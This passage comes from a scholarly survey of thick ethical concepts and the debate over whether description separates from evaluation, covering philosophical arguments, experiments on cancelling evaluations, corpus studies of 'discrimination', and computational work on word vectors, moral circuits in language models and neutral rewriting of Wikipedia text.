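Williams does give some support to the idea of evaluation without "good" or "bad". He imagined a "hypertraditional" society whose members never step back to reflect on their way of life, and who therefore have thick concepts but no thin ones. He thought they could still have ethical knowledge, such as when they correctly judge that one of their thick concepts applies to an act. If such a society is possible, a thick concept doesn't have to contain a thin one. Separabilists can reply that people who use thick concepts to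 condemn one another already have the concept of badness, even if they have no word for it.

Roberts acknowledges that if the evaluation in "tactful" is not a way of calling something good, we can decide that an act is tactful without deciding that it is good in any way. This makes it harder to explain Kyle's observation that "Nancy is generous, and she's not good in any way" sounds contradictory. Roberts also admits that inseparabilists haven't yet said what makes a concept evaluative, though she suggests one possible mark, which is that disputes about how to apply the concept can't be settled by decree.

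### Facts that depend on values

Hilary Putnam used thick words to attack a sharp distinction between facts and values. In an example that Millgram quotes, someone says that John is very inconsiderate, thinks only of himself and would do practically anything for money. Each of these statements may be a plain description, but the speaker hardly needs to add that John is not a very good person. Putnam also imagined "super-Benthamites", whose values are so different from ours that they gradually develop different concepts for describing how people treat one another. He thought we couldn't say that they disagreed with us only about values, because each side would find the other's description of most human situations inadequate.

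Millgram replies that the two groups may just be selecting different facts. Putnam can answer this because he took truth to be what it would be rational to accept under ideal conditions, and we could not accept the super-Benthamites' overall account of human life. But the argument then depends on his theory of truth, not on thick concepts. Millgram points out that Putnam makes the same argument using a description of a room that leaves out the furniture.

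According to Millgram, everyone accepts that we use thick concepts, but nobody has shown how it follows that facts and values are inseparable. He adapts Hare's suggestion about scare quotes and introduces "courageous\*" for whatever "courageous" describes, without the praise. A critic might object that we can understand the new word only if we already understand "courageous". Millgram answers that a word's origin doesn't settle this. The word "debugging" comes from "bug", but a novice programmer can learn it without thinking about insects. It is hard to see, though, how anyone could understand "hat-rack" without knowing what a hat is. Inseparabilists need "courageous\*" to be like "hat-rack", and Millgram thinks they can't just assume that it is. Their best answer is to point to cases like the chocolate case, where an outsider's neutral rules keep failing until he starts to weigh things as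 the community does. The strength of that answer depends on the cases, since a cleverer outsider might find a neutral rule that works.

Millgram also doubts that it would matter if people had to share an evaluative perspective to see certain facts, since nobody could discern any facts without a liver, and facts are still distinct from livers. An inseparabilist can reply that a liver only keeps the observer alive, whereas the evaluation helps determine which acts are cruel. Millgram anticipates this reply and argues that even if evaluation helps determine what a word applies to, we can still state two separate conditions, just as "delicious" might mean roughly that something is food of a certain kind and that the speaker likes it. The inseparabilist then has to deny that we can state the evaluative condition for "cruel" separately. "Bad" may be too general, and "bad in the way that cruel acts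 are bad" uses the word it is supposed to explain.

In an earlier argument, from 1979, McDowell claimed that if we reduced what virtuous people do to a set of rules, we would eventually find cases where applying the rules mechanically struck us as wrong. Millgram replies that ordinary rules have exceptions too. A judge who sees who won a competition has a reason to give that person the prize, but might prudently do otherwise if the mafia had chosen a different winner. We can still separate the fact about who won from the rule that the winner gets the prize. McDowell's argument is stronger if, as he believed, truly grasping a virtue never leads anyone to act wrongly, but Millgram sees no reason to think anyone has ever had such a concept.

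### Does the argument refute non-cognitivism?

McDowell intended his argument as an objection to non-cognitivists, who hold that moral judgments express attitudes and not beliefs. Blomberg reconstructs it from four claims:

- People can apply at least some moral words genuinely, so that they are following a standard and not just venting their feelings.
- If non-cognitivism is true, people who apply a word genuinely are picking out a natural kind of thing.
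- An outsider could learn to recognise any such kind.
- There is at least one genuine moral word whose extension no outsider could learn.

If all four are true, non-cognitivism is false. But non-cognitivists need not accept them all. A. J. Ayer and Stevenson rejected the claim that people apply moral words genuinely, and Hare rejected the claim that some words would defeat an outsider. Allan Gibbard and Blackburn deny that genuine application requires a natural kind. Blackburn thinks we are consistent enough if we worry when we react differently to two cases and can't find a difference between them. He is therefore willing to accept that "funny", for instance, is shapeless.

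A defender of McDowell could object that this standard is too easy to meet, since any two cases differ in some way. Blackburn can reply that we have to decide which differences matter, and that this is itself a moral question. Inseparabilists may do better to stop attacking non-cognitivism. Roberts thinks it is an open question whether non-cognitivists can be inseparabilists too, so Blomberg's objections do not affect inseparability itself.

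### Other words that resist paraphrase

Context might explain why nobody can paraphrase thick terms in neutral words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that how offensive a remark has to be to count as rude may vary with the situation, and that a person can be generous with money, with time or emotionally. If so, we shouldn't expect a single paraphrase to work in every context. We shouldn't expect one for "tall" either, because no particular height makes a person tall in every conversation.

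Inseparabilists can answer that an outsider could learn how "tall" varies by finding out whom the speakers are comparing. In the chocolate example, whether the refusal is cruel depends on how much the child's comfort matters, so an outsider who knows everything about the setting still has to make an evaluation. But this doesn't rule out Elstein and Hurka's approach, which builds such judgments into the description.

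Väyrynen thinks the difficulty is even more widespread. "Red" and "horse" are hard to define, and it seems impossible to specify everything that is painful without using the concept of pain. Yet "painful" is not an evaluative word. Millgram similarly argues that people usually introduce a new word because the existing ones are inadequate, so we should expect most words to be hard to define. McDowell might welcome these comparisons, since he thought that people couldn't even continue a series of numbers correctly without training in the practice. But if the difficulty arises almost everywhere, it doesn't show that there is anything special about values.

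The argument might not even show that "cruel" is an evaluative word. Väyrynen suggests that cruel acts could share a neutral similarity, being cruel, that no other words capture. The outsider would then need the word "cruel" but not its evaluative point. Inseparabilists can reply that the outsider already has words for the child's teeth, her feelings and the chocolate, and goes wrong because he doesn't know which of them matters most. But this reply shows only that he has to evaluate something, not that the evaluation is inseparable from the description.

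### What would count against the outsider premise

An outsider who learned to use "cruel" correctly without grasping its evaluative point would disprove the premise that this is impossible. A fair test would need new cases, including some, like the spinal tap, where a superficial rule gives the wrong answer. Predicting what the community will condemn, as Hare's observer predicts what people will esteem, would not be enough. Matching the community's usage would not quite be enough either, because, as Väyrynen notes, its members can be wrong about what their own word applies to.

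The descriptions given to the outsider would also have to be neutral. This is hard to arrange, because Roberts expects inseparabilists to treat even "suffering" as an evaluative notion. They could then say that an outsider who was told which cases involved suffering already had part of the evaluation.

An outsider's failure, even if repeated, would be hard to interpret because it would fit two explanations. If Elstein and Hurka's approach is right, he could succeed in principle but probably won't, because the neutral pattern is so hard to detect. Inseparabilists think he will fail because there is no such pattern.

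A trained classifier that reliably picked out cruel acts might not refute shapelessness either. Blomberg reports an argument of Dancy's that draws on connectionist models (networks that learn from examples without explicit rules) to conclude that it is at least possible for a natural creature to master a shapeless concept. If Dancy is right, the classifier might show that an outsider can learn the word, but to refute shapelessness someone would also have to identify a neutral similarity that the acts share.

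## Do speakers treat the evaluation as part of what is said?

Kyle finds "Nancy is generous, and she's not good in any way" contradictory, but it shouldn't be if the praise is a conversational implicature. Philosophers mostly relied on their own intuitions about such sentences until Willemsen and Reuter (2021) ran what they believed was the first experiment on the question, reported in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*.

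The researchers recruited 868 adult native speakers of English online, taught them what "contradict" means, and excluded 89 who failed both test questions, leaving 779. Participants read sentences from an imaginary speaker, Sally, such as "Amy is rude, but by that I am not saying something negative about Amy," and rated whether Sally contradicted herself, from 1 ("definitely not") to 9 ("definitely yes"). Some participants read about a person's character, as in this example, and others read about her behaviour the week before.

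The negative words were "cowardly", "cruel", "manipulative", "rude", "selfish" and "vicious". The positive ones were "compassionate", "courageous", "friendly", "generous", "honest" and "virtuous". For comparison, other participants read sentences in which Sally withdrew an entailment or a conversational implicature. In one entailment example, she called something a couch but denied saying it was a piece of furniture. Some implicatures were "generalised", meaning they arise in most conversations. For instance, "Zoe ate some of the cookies" normally suggests that she didn't eat them all. Others were "particularised", meaning they depend on the situation, as when someone remarks that a chocolate is good value and means that we should buy it.

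| What Sally withdraws | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Entailment | 7.33 |
| Evaluation in a negative word, about behaviour | 7.29 |
| Evaluation in a negative word, about character | 7.21 |
| Evaluation in a positive word, about character | 6.22 |
| Evaluation in a positive word, about behaviour | 5.98 |
| Generalised conversational implicature | 3.04 |
| Particularised conversational implicature | 2.70 |

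Positive and negative thick words together averaged 6.64 for behaviour and 6.72 for character. Both averages differ significantly from those for entailments and implicatures, so neither prediction that Willemsen and Reuter tested was exactly right. But the thick words scored less than 0.7 points below the entailments and at least 3.6 points above the implicatures. The negative words alone did not differ significantly from the entailments.

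### Which views fit the ratings

The ratings count against the view that the evaluation is an ordinary conversational implicature. Willemsen and Reuter attribute a version of this view to both Blackburn and Väyrynen. But the background implication Väyrynen describes is also hard to withdraw, so he should expect high ratings.

Most of his opponents should also expect these results. Speakers can't easily withdraw an entailment, a presupposition or a conventional implicature, so Kyle, Cepollaro and Stojanovic, and Zakkou can all accept them. Inseparabilists can too, since they never thought a speaker could remove the condemnation from "cruel" and keep the rest. Even someone who treats the evaluation as Frege treated the contempt in "cur" could say that a convention attaches it to the word, and that a speaker can't cancel a convention by saying she doesn't mean it.

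To choose between these views, researchers would have to ask different questions, such as whether the evaluation survives in "Amy isn't rude", or whether a sentence is true if the description fits and the evaluation doesn't. The minister's supporter faces the second question. A participant who hears a contradiction in "cowardly, but I am not saying anything negative" hasn't told us whether he would call the supporter's opponents mistaken or just unfair.

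The choice of words also limits the result. Willemsen and Reuter left out terms whose values many people reject, such as those connected with religion and sexual morality. This made the ratings easier to interpret, but the theories' predictions differ most clearly for "chaste", "lewd" and "blasphemous".

### Contradictory or just odd?

People's ratings are an imperfect guide to whether a sentence is a logical contradiction. Among the entailments, the sentence about a widow averaged 8.14, but the one about a lake averaged only 6.10, below the 6.60 for withdrawing the praise in "compassionate" behaviour. The implicatures ranged from 1.50 to 4.34. An average of about 6 could therefore come from an entailment that some participants missed, or from something weaker that most found hard to withdraw.

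A sentence can also sound wrong even though it could be true, as in Moore's paradox ("It's raining but I don't believe it's raining"). Expressivists, who think moral statements express attitudes, often say that "Murder is wrong" expresses disapproval the way "It's raining" expresses a belief. If so, "Murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it" should sound just as odd.

Soria-Ruiz and Franzén (2023), in *Moral and Moorean Incoherencies*, tested this in four small studies. They first checked that Moore's paradox works as well with "wrong" as with a non-moral word, "common". In the next study, 48 participants judged whether sentences made sense. Some sentences denied that the speaker thought murder was wrong, others denied that she disapproved of it, and matching versions said the same about somebody else. The researchers also used sentences about volunteering, eating meat and an unspecified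 act ("what she did") to keep participants' own moral opinions from determining the results.

Sentences about disapproval and sentences about belief both made less sense with "I" than with another person's name, but the difference was smaller for disapproval. Participants accepted "wrong but I don't disapprove of it" about half the time. Adding "under any circumstance" to rule out exceptions did not significantly change the difference between "I" and "Bill", but adding "that's my opinion" after "Murder is wrong" increased it. This suggests that some participants had understood "wrong" as a report of what society thinks, which a speaker can give without agreeing.

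The comparison with Moore's paradox is not entirely fair, however. Soria-Ruiz and Franzén excluded anyone who accepted more than half of the first-person Moore sentences or rejected more than half of the third-person ones, which removed 32 of the 80 participants in the first of these three studies. This selection guaranteed a strong contrast for belief among the remaining participants but not for disapproval, so it may explain some of the difference between the two contrasts.

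A larger study points further away from expressivism. Bauer (2026), in *Talk*, reproduces the abstract of a presentation that Willemsen and Lucien Baumgartner were to give in June 2026 on a preregistered experiment with 1,200 participants. They varied whether the moral word was thick or thin and positive or negative, whether the sentence was about the speaker or somebody else, and whether it denied belief or disapproval. They report that moral statements resemble Moore's paradox in important ways, but that people find it largely acceptable to call an action wrong without disapproving of it. If that is right, the evaluation in a moral word is not just a display of the speaker's attitude. People who deny that an action can be rude without being negative may still accept that a speaker can call it both without disapproving of it.

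### Why praise is easier to withdraw

In every pair of opposites that Willemsen and Reuter tested, the negative word received the higher rating, a pattern researchers call the polarity effect. For behaviour, "cowardly" averaged 6.45 and "courageous" 5.38. "Cruel" had the highest average, 8.05, and "honest" the lowest, 5.12. None of the philosophical theories predicted this effect, because they treat "generous" and "selfish" as the same kind of word.

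One explanation is that people can easily think of someone who was too honest, or honest for the wrong reasons, but find it hard to imagine someone being cruel in a good way. Participants took slightly longer over the positive words, as they might if they were searching for such cases. But this explanation works better for single acts than for character, since honesty as a trait usually does more good than harm, and the effect appeared for both. A second explanation is that a careless criticism can ruin someone's reputation, so people are less willing to let a speaker take it back.

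Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference*, propose a third. We expect people to be reasonably honest and friendly, so an act can be friendly without deserving praise, whereas a rude act usually falls below what we expect. Acts that are desirable but no better than expected fall in what they call the "zone of moral indifference", and they think speakers use positive words for these acts in a "deflated" way.

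Their first experiment reworded the earlier sentences to remove an ambiguity. Someone who calls Tom honest but denies saying anything positive might mean that he was tactlessly honest, and so be criticising him. In the new sentences, the speaker therefore denied saying anything positive or negative and added, "I mean this in a fully neutral way." Each of 700 participants rated one sentence. The polarity effect remained. Ratings for positive thick words averaged 4.90, close to the midpoint of 5, but few people chose a rating near the middle. The most common ratings for positive words were 1 and 9, while ratings for negative words and for descriptive words such as "ordinary" each had a single peak.

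Willemsen and colleagues think the two peaks correspond to two uses of the words and count against the explanation based on reputation. If people were just more lenient about withdrawn praise, the ratings should have moved down together rather than splitting. The argument is reasonable, but since each participant saw only one sentence, the split shows that people disagree with one another, not that the same person uses "friendly" in both ways.

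In the second experiment, 340 people read that Tom's action was, for instance, honest or cruel, and rated how it compared with what they expected of people in general, on a scale of 1 to 9 where 5 meant exactly as expected. Answers about negative words averaged 1.66 points from the middle, and answers about positive words 0.91. Participants also said how strongly they approved or disapproved of people doing such things. The researchers found no significant difference in strength between approval and disapproval at their threshold of 0.01, but the difference would have been significant at the more common 0.05 (p = 0.025).

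The third experiment varied expectations directly. In one story, a company expects its employees to be collegial. Eric says "Good morning" to Andrew, who either just returns the greeting or smiles and also wishes him luck with his presentation. A colleague then calls what Andrew did friendly. The 505 participants, some of whom read a similar story about "compassionate", rated how positively the colleague was using the word or how much praise he was expressing. Both ratings were lower when Andrew had only returned the greeting, and the odds of a completely neutral rating were 4.6 times as high. But Andrew also did more in the second version, so participants may have been responding to a kinder act rather than to an expectation he exceeded. Willemsen and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule this out.

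A deflated use of positive words would not necessarily refute Kyle, who needs only the weak claim that a friendly act is good in a way. Willemsen and colleagues describe acts in the zone of moral indifference as still desirable. A speaker who calls Andrew's greeting friendly and then denies saying anything positive may be refusing to praise him, without denying that returning a greeting is good in a way. An experiment would have to use Kyle's own wording, "not good in any way", to settle this.

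The explanation may not apply everywhere, since expectations vary between cultures. All participants in the three experiments were native speakers of English from Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom or the United States. The experiments also tested only moral words, so the results might differ for words such as "gullible" or "tasty". Willemsen and colleagues report that an earlier study by members of their group found the effect for thin words such as "good" and "bad" too, even though calling something good seems to be nothing more than saying something positive about it.

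### How "discrimination" became a criticism

The word "discrimination" may have changed in the way Frege allowed for, from suggesting condemnation to asserting it. Some philosophers hold that calling a policy discriminatory already condemns it, so that "wrongful discrimination" is redundant. Others use the word for treating people differently because of the social groups they belong to, and think this is sometimes acceptable.

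In *Wrongful discrimination*, Willemsen, Degn and colleagues (2024) first looked at news articles published since 2010. Writers tend to join adjectives of the same polarity with "and", so the researchers collected the adjectives joined to "discriminatory", as in "unjust and discriminatory". The 20 most common had an average sentiment of −0.512 on a scale from −1 to +1, compared with 0.109 for adjectives joined to "selective", which has a similar descriptive meaning.

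They then searched American texts from the past two centuries. In the early nineteenth century, the adjectives before "discrimination" were mostly positive, such as "nice", "just" and "careful". An 1846 article, for example, describes a writer summing up a preacher's qualities "with nice discrimination". From the 1860s, the most common phrases were "unjust discrimination" and "unfair discrimination". These declined sharply from the 1930s, when people began to write mainly about particular kinds of discrimination, above all "racial discrimination". Willemsen, Degn and colleagues conclude that writers stopped adding "unjust" because the noun had come to express disapproval by itself.

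This is plausible, but the early examples seem to involve a different sense of the word. "Nice discrimination" is a talent for noticing fine differences, and English still has that sense in "a discriminating reader". The later change from "unjust discrimination" to "racial discrimination" is better evidence, because "unjust discrimination" is about how people treat others. But "racial" may have replaced "unjust" partly because politics had changed and people needed to say which kind of discrimination they meant.

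Two experiments tested present-day usage with sentences in which a speaker called a company's policy or someone's behaviour discriminatory, then denied that it was morally wrong or denied saying anything negative about it. In the first experiment, with 1,019 participants, average ratings for "discriminatory" ranged from 5.05 to 6.19 and were always higher than those for "selective", "preferential" and "differential", but many participants had trouble understanding "differential". The second experiment, with 1,256 participants, dropped that word and compared "discriminatory" with other kinds of criticism.

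| Words | "…but it is not morally wrong" | "…but I am not saying something negative" |
|---|---|---|
| "new", "common", "unexpected" | 1.80 | 1.90 |
| "selective" | 2.46 | 2.56 |
| "unfair", "disrespectful", "offensive" | 3.81 | 6.94 |
| "discriminatory" | 6.00 | 6.16 |
| "racist", "sexist", "homophobic" | 7.23 | 6.26 |

The wording of the denial makes a large difference for "unfair", "disrespectful" and "offensive". Most people see little contradiction in calling a remark offensive but not morally wrong, but they see much more in calling it offensive while claiming to say nothing negative. If these words entail an evaluation, it is probably weaker than moral wrongness, such as Kyle's "bad in a way". A researcher who tested them only with "not morally wrong" might conclude that the evaluation is easy to cancel.

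"Discriminatory" seems to be more closely tied to wrongness. Willemsen, Degn and colleagues infer that "discrimination is wrongful" is a tautology, which is a stronger claim than their figures support. An average of 6.00 is only one point above the middle of the scale. Participants may also have reacted to the opinion in the sentence rather than to its logic. "The company used slave labour, but it was not morally wrong" is shocking, but a person could believe it without contradiction. People who are convinced that discrimination is always wrong may likewise object to the test sentence because they find it shocking rather than contradictory.

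### Evaluations and reasons to act

Williams called thick concepts action-guiding. In *Does Evaluative Language Provide Reasons to Act?*, Willemsen and Martens studied whether speakers convey a reason to act as firmly as they convey the evaluation. In their first study, 400 participants read about Sally, who lists the pros and cons of an option and writes, for example, "Doing this would be cruel." Participants rated how strongly this would count for or against the option, from −4 (against) to 4 (in favour). Negative thick words averaged −2.43, positive ones 2.39, and descriptive words such as "pragmatic" and "ordinary" 1.11. The results were similar in a second study, where another person made the remark to Sally.

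A third study, with 601 participants, used the contradiction test. Sally said that what Robin did was cruel but denied saying that Robin should have acted differently. Contradiction ratings averaged 3.80 for sentences with evaluative words, close to the 3.66 for generalised implicatures and far below the 8.01 for entailments. The average for thick words alone was 2.99. So people seem quite willing to let a speaker take back the advice in "cruel", even though they think she can't take back the criticism.

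Despite this result, cruelty could still give people a reason to avoid an act. "Robin should have acted differently" is a judgment about everything that mattered in the situation, while Williams's claim concerns one reason that others might outweigh. A surgeon who had to operate without anaesthetic might accept that there was a strong reason not to cause the pain and still deny that she should have stopped. Willemsen and Martens mention a possibility of this kind, and also suggest that participants may have imagined a speaker who had an opinion but didn't think it was her place to give advice.

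### Evidence from word frequencies

A list of thick words usually starts from a philosopher's judgment about which words belong. Sentiment dictionaries can't replace that judgment, because they also give high scores to words for pleasant or unpleasant things. In one dictionary, "sunny" has the same score as "honest", and "moldy" the same as "rude".

Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen (2023), in *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, suggest using "truly" and "really" instead. "Truly honest" sounds natural, while "truly sunny" is a little strange. They counted how often each word came before 45 adjectives in a large collection of American English. If *t* and *r* are the numbers of times that "truly" and "really" modify an adjective per thousand uses, its score is

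½ (*t* / 0.836 + *r* / 5.60),

where 0.836 and 5.60 are the averages for all 45 adjectives. An adjective that is average in both respects therefore scores 1. "Courageous" has a *t* of 2.74 and an *r* of 4.22, which gives 2.02.

Thin words averaged 2.31, moral thick words 0.99, and other thick words, such as "funny" and "ugly", 1.75. Words like "sunny" averaged 0.25 and purely descriptive ones 0.22. "Very" goes with "tall" almost as often as with "bad", so a preference for intensifying certain adjectives doesn't fully explain the difference. After leaving out two words with extreme scores, Reuter and colleagues used a statistical model to sort the adjectives into evaluative and non-evaluative ones. The model agreed with their classification for 90.7 per cent of the adjectives, but with so few words the uncertainty range is about 78 to 97 per cent. The scores can also depend on the source,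 as with "generous", which scored 0.63 in the main collection and 1.51 on Reddit.

One of the model's four mistakes was classifying "cruel" as non-evaluative, with a score of only 0.56. Yet "cruel" had the highest contradiction rating of all the thick words Willemsen and Reuter tested. "Courageous" had the highest corpus score of any moral thick word but one of the lowest contradiction ratings. How often people emphasise an evaluation is evidently a poor guide to how firmly it is attached to the word. Perhaps people rarely say "truly cruel" because "cruel" is already strong enough.

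Other patterns in texts may be more closely related to cancellability. *An experimental and computational study of thick terms* (2022), a conference paper from Tilburg University, combines a cancellability task with a cloze task, in which people fill in a missing word. Its computational models predicted the results of both tasks from how pleasant or unpleasant a word is and which other words tend to occur near it in large collections of text. The paper attributes this to automatic associations that people presumably acquire by repeatedly meeting the same words together. That would fit Väyrynen's view, but "cruel" would also occur near the same unpleasant words if it did entail that something was bad, because people would then use it mainly when writing about bad things.

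## Can a machine recover the description without the evaluation?

Software that learns word meanings from neighbouring words tends to mix what a word describes with how people feel about it. It gives each word a vector, a long list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020) observed in *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?* that in political text these vectors group words by party as well as by subject. A search for "taxpayer-funded healthcare" may therefore return "horror stories" at least as readily as "affordable healthcare".

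If description and evaluation are separable, it might be possible to split such a vector into descriptive and evaluative parts, or to rewrite a loaded sentence to keep only its description, and engineers have tried both.

### Splitting a word's vector

Webson and colleagues use "denotation" for what a word refers to and "connotation" for the rest of its meaning. They trace the idea to Frege's distinction between reference and sense, though Frege would have classed the contempt in "cur" as tone, not sense.

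Their program replaces each word's vector with a denotation vector and a connotation vector. One version learned from speeches in the US Congress between 1981 and 2011, which the researchers labelled with the speaker's party and the policy topic under debate. Small networks called probes try to predict these labels from the vectors. The program adjusts the denotation vectors so that one probe can predict the topic from them, but another can only guess at the party. It does this by minimising

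σ(topic error) + σ(party signal),

where the party signal measures how far the second probe's predictions are from an even split, and σ turns each quantity into a number between 0 and 1. The method is "adversarial" because the party probe keeps learning too, so the program has to hide the party from an opponent that is getting better at finding it. The program trains the connotation vectors the opposite way, to show the party and hide the topic. A further network has to rebuild the original vector from the two new ones. Without it, the program would keep only what helps to predict the labels.

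To check the result, the researchers took words that one party used much more than the other, found each word's ten nearest neighbours, and counted how many shared its topic or its party.

| Vectors | Neighbours with the same topic | Neighbours with the same party |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 35% | 76% |
| Denotation | 53% | 59% |
| Connotation | 7% | 98% |

The vectors moved in the intended directions, but results for particular word pairs were mixed. "Estate tax" and "death tax", which name the same tax, became slightly more similar in denotation and much less similar in connotation. In this version, "undocumented workers" and "illegal aliens", the pair in the paper's title, instead became less similar in denotation and more similar in connotation.

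The researchers ran a more practical test with a search engine, using vectors from a version of the program that had learned from partisan news articles. With the original vectors, 57 per cent of the articles returned for right-leaning queries came from right-leaning outlets, while the denotation vectors produced an almost even balance. The researchers also judged the relevance of the top ten results for a sample of ten queries. They found 78 per cent relevant with the original vectors, 37 per cent with the denotation vectors, and 64 per cent with the connotation vectors, which were supposed to contain the slant and not the subject. The sample is small, but it suggests that the program had removed a good deal of description along with the politics. Webson and colleagues expect better labels to help, since the news articles had no topic labels.

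The method can't test separability because it assumes it. To make up for the missing labels, they reasoned that meaning has two parts, so any part of a vector that doesn't help to predict an outlet's politics must be denotation. The program would have produced two sets of vectors whether or not this was true. The speeches also came with each speaker's home state, so the same method could have split the vectors into a part that predicts the state and a remainder. That split wouldn't show that the meaning of "tax" has a component for home states.

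The labels, a speaker's party and a topic, are also only rough substitutes for the evaluation and extension that philosophers disagree about. The researchers list "waterboarding" and "interrogation" as having the same denotation, but most interrogations don't involve waterboarding. Even "undocumented workers" and "illegal aliens" may only overlap, because not everyone without papers has a job. Foster argues that slurs and their supposed counterparts also only overlap.

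### One mechanism for many verdicts

Researchers can look for a division that training has already produced in a model instead of imposing one. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) examined 14 models with publicly available weights. Earlier researchers had labelled some internal components "moral" because they affect how a model completes a prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". But a component might be responding to the prompt's moral subject, its request for a judgment or the word "morally".

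To tell them apart, Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in only a few words. In one moral pair, someone is "comforting" or "mocking" a crying child. Other pairs involve prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or evidence, such as "trimming" or "hacking" the hedges in front of a historic mansion. A third group doesn't involve anyone's conduct, such as a harvest after steady rain or severe drought. Five annotators rated the pairs without knowing the intended categories, and 227 pairs passed. The researchers showed the models each phrase twice, once followed by "is morally" and once by only "is".

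The researchers scored a model's verdict as the total probability of 14 approving next words, such as "acceptable" and "good", minus that of 14 disapproving ones. They then studied attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words in a prompt to later ones. To measure a head's effect, they ran the model on the phrase about mocking, replaced that head's output with its output from the phrase about comforting, and recorded how much the verdict score changed.

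In each model they had already picked the ten heads that looked most specific to moral prompts. On the new pairs, these heads were just as important for other norms. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on the prudential, etiquette, aesthetic and evidential pairs, was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5 per cent confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Even for phrases like those about the harvest, these heads had about four times the share of ten heads chosen at random.

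The researchers also looked at "features", recurring patterns that a separate program finds in a model's internal state. Many of the features that had seemed moral were mostly responding to the word "morally". When a descriptive phrase ended in "is morally", as in the absurd "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally", these features were 70 to 99 per cent as active as they were for moral phrases. Without the word, they were nearly inactive even for moral phrases.

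The models still distinguish the standards. When they completed "is a matter of", whichever of the five standards they rated most likely matched the annotators' choice for 81 to 92 per cent of the prompts. The researchers also found a single direction that makes every kind of verdict more favourable when added to the models' internal states.

A separabilist might welcome these results, which suggest that the models have a general "good or bad" signal and information about which standard applies, much as Elstein and Hurka think "cruel" combines a thin evaluation with other content. But the experiment measured verdicts in thin words like "good" and "wrong", so we should expect a shared route to those words even if cruelty and ugliness are bad in quite different ways. When the models instead chose between options labelled A and B, only about half of them were affected more by removing the ten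 heads than by removing any of the random sets.

Also, no pair varies the evaluation while keeping the description fixed. Mocking a child, for example, is a different act from comforting one. Even if a model did process description and evaluation separately, we could not infer from that what makes a sentence true. A person might use different parts of the brain to recognise fear and to assign blame, and "cowardly" might still apply only to people who deserve blame.

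### What neutral rewriting changes

Wikipedia's policy requires a neutral point of view, so its editors have rewritten loaded sentences for years. In 2013, Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky, in *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*, analysed 100 edits for which the editor had cited this policy. In 57, the editor removed one-sided or emphatic wording, for example by changing "McMansions" to "homes". The other 43 concerned whether the text presented something as true, as when an editor changed "revealed" to "indicated". Readers find such wording hard to spot. When the researchers showed people 230 biased sentences and asked which word was responsible, the most popular answer was right for only 37 per cent of the sentences.

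An edit may make a sentence more neutral without preserving its truth conditions. If Frege is right, changing "cur" to "dog" does preserve them. But suppose an editor changes "The report revealed that the minister had taken a bribe" to "The report claimed that the minister had taken a bribe." If she never took one, the second sentence can be true but the first cannot. The sentences also differ when negated. "The report did not reveal that the minister had taken a bribe" still suggests that she took one, whereas "The report did not claim that the minister had taken a bribe" does not. The original sentence presupposes that she took a bribe, and the edit removes that presupposition.

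"Claimed" also hints at doubt, so Wikipedia editors sometimes replace it with "stated". Both words report that someone said something is true, and they differ only in how credible they make it sound. That makes them closer to Frege's pair than "revealed" and "claimed" are. The table applies the same question to "cur" and to several edits from Wikipedia.

| Change | Could the new sentence be true and the original false? |
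|---|---|
| "cur" to "dog" | Not according to Frege |
| "claimed" to "stated" | Probably not |
| "murdered" to "killed" | Yes, if the killing was an accident |
| "McMansions" to "homes" | Yes, if they were cottages |
| "revealing" to "alleging" a conspiracy | Yes, if there was no conspiracy |
| "liberated" to "captured" a city | Disputed, because "liberated" may require that the city became free |

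### How researchers score "the same content"

Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, collected about 180,000 Wikipedia sentences from before and after such edits and trained two systems to imitate the editors. One system first estimates the probability *p* that each word is biased. It then adds *p* times a learned vector *v* to the internal representation *h* of that word,

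*h*′ = *h* + *p* · *v*,

which tells a second network where to make changes. The other system rewrites the sentence in a single step. The researchers trained and tested both on sentences in which the editor had changed or deleted just one word.

BLEU, the measure used to score the rewrites, is based on how many words and short phrases two texts share. Compared with the editors' versions, the better system scored 93.94 out of 100, but a program that copied every biased sentence unchanged would have scored 91.33. BLEU also gives similar scores to all one-word changes, whether they replace "cur" with "dog" or "revealed" with "claimed". In one example, a system changed "Activists have filed a lawsuit" to "Critics have filed a lawsuit", which keeps nearly all the words but may be false.

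The researchers also asked people how much each rewrite had changed the meaning, from 0 (identical) to 4 (totally different). BLEU scores were only weakly related to their answers. The Wikipedia editors' own changes averaged 1.13, compared with 1.00 for the two-stage system and 0.76 for the one-step system. Of the three, the editors also reduced bias the most and the one-step system the least. This might mean that a text cannot become more neutral without losing content, or that some raters gave higher scores when only the contempt had gone, since the scale asked about "meaning" as a whole. Agreement between raters was only fair.

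The editors weren't trying to preserve truth conditions. Recasens and colleagues point out that "revealed" is unbiased if everyone accepts that what it introduces is true. Whether to change it depends on facts that the sentence alone doesn't settle, so Pryzant and colleagues suggest combining neutral rewriting with fact-checking. Their systems also tended to delete words rather than find good replacements. Deleting "damn" from a sentence removes only an attitude, but deleting "cowardly" from the sentence about the minister also removes the claim that she was afraid.

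Since then, researchers have largely moved from training specialised systems to prompting general language models. Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Like an AI*, asked GPT-4 to apply Wikipedia's policy. It removed 79 per cent of the words that editors had removed, but also made many changes they had not. Crowdworkers judged its versions more neutral than the editors' in 70 per cent of cases. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) tries to prevent unwanted additions with a prompt that tells the model to copy the sentence unchanged if the policy calls for information the sentence doesn't contain.

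Researchers still use measures of overlap. *AutoJourn* (2026), a system for automated journalism, uses models trained on the Wikipedia pairs. It reports a score of about 0.96 on ROUGE, another measure of shared wording, and a fall of 82 to 85 per cent in the probability of bias estimated by an automatic detector. But editors changed on average only about four words in a sentence of 28, so an unchanged copy would also get a high ROUGE score. Comparing vectors instead of words doesn't solve this problem. *Neutralizing the Narrative* (2025) tested three prompts for removing bias from news, and the one that required the fewest changes got the highest vector similarity.

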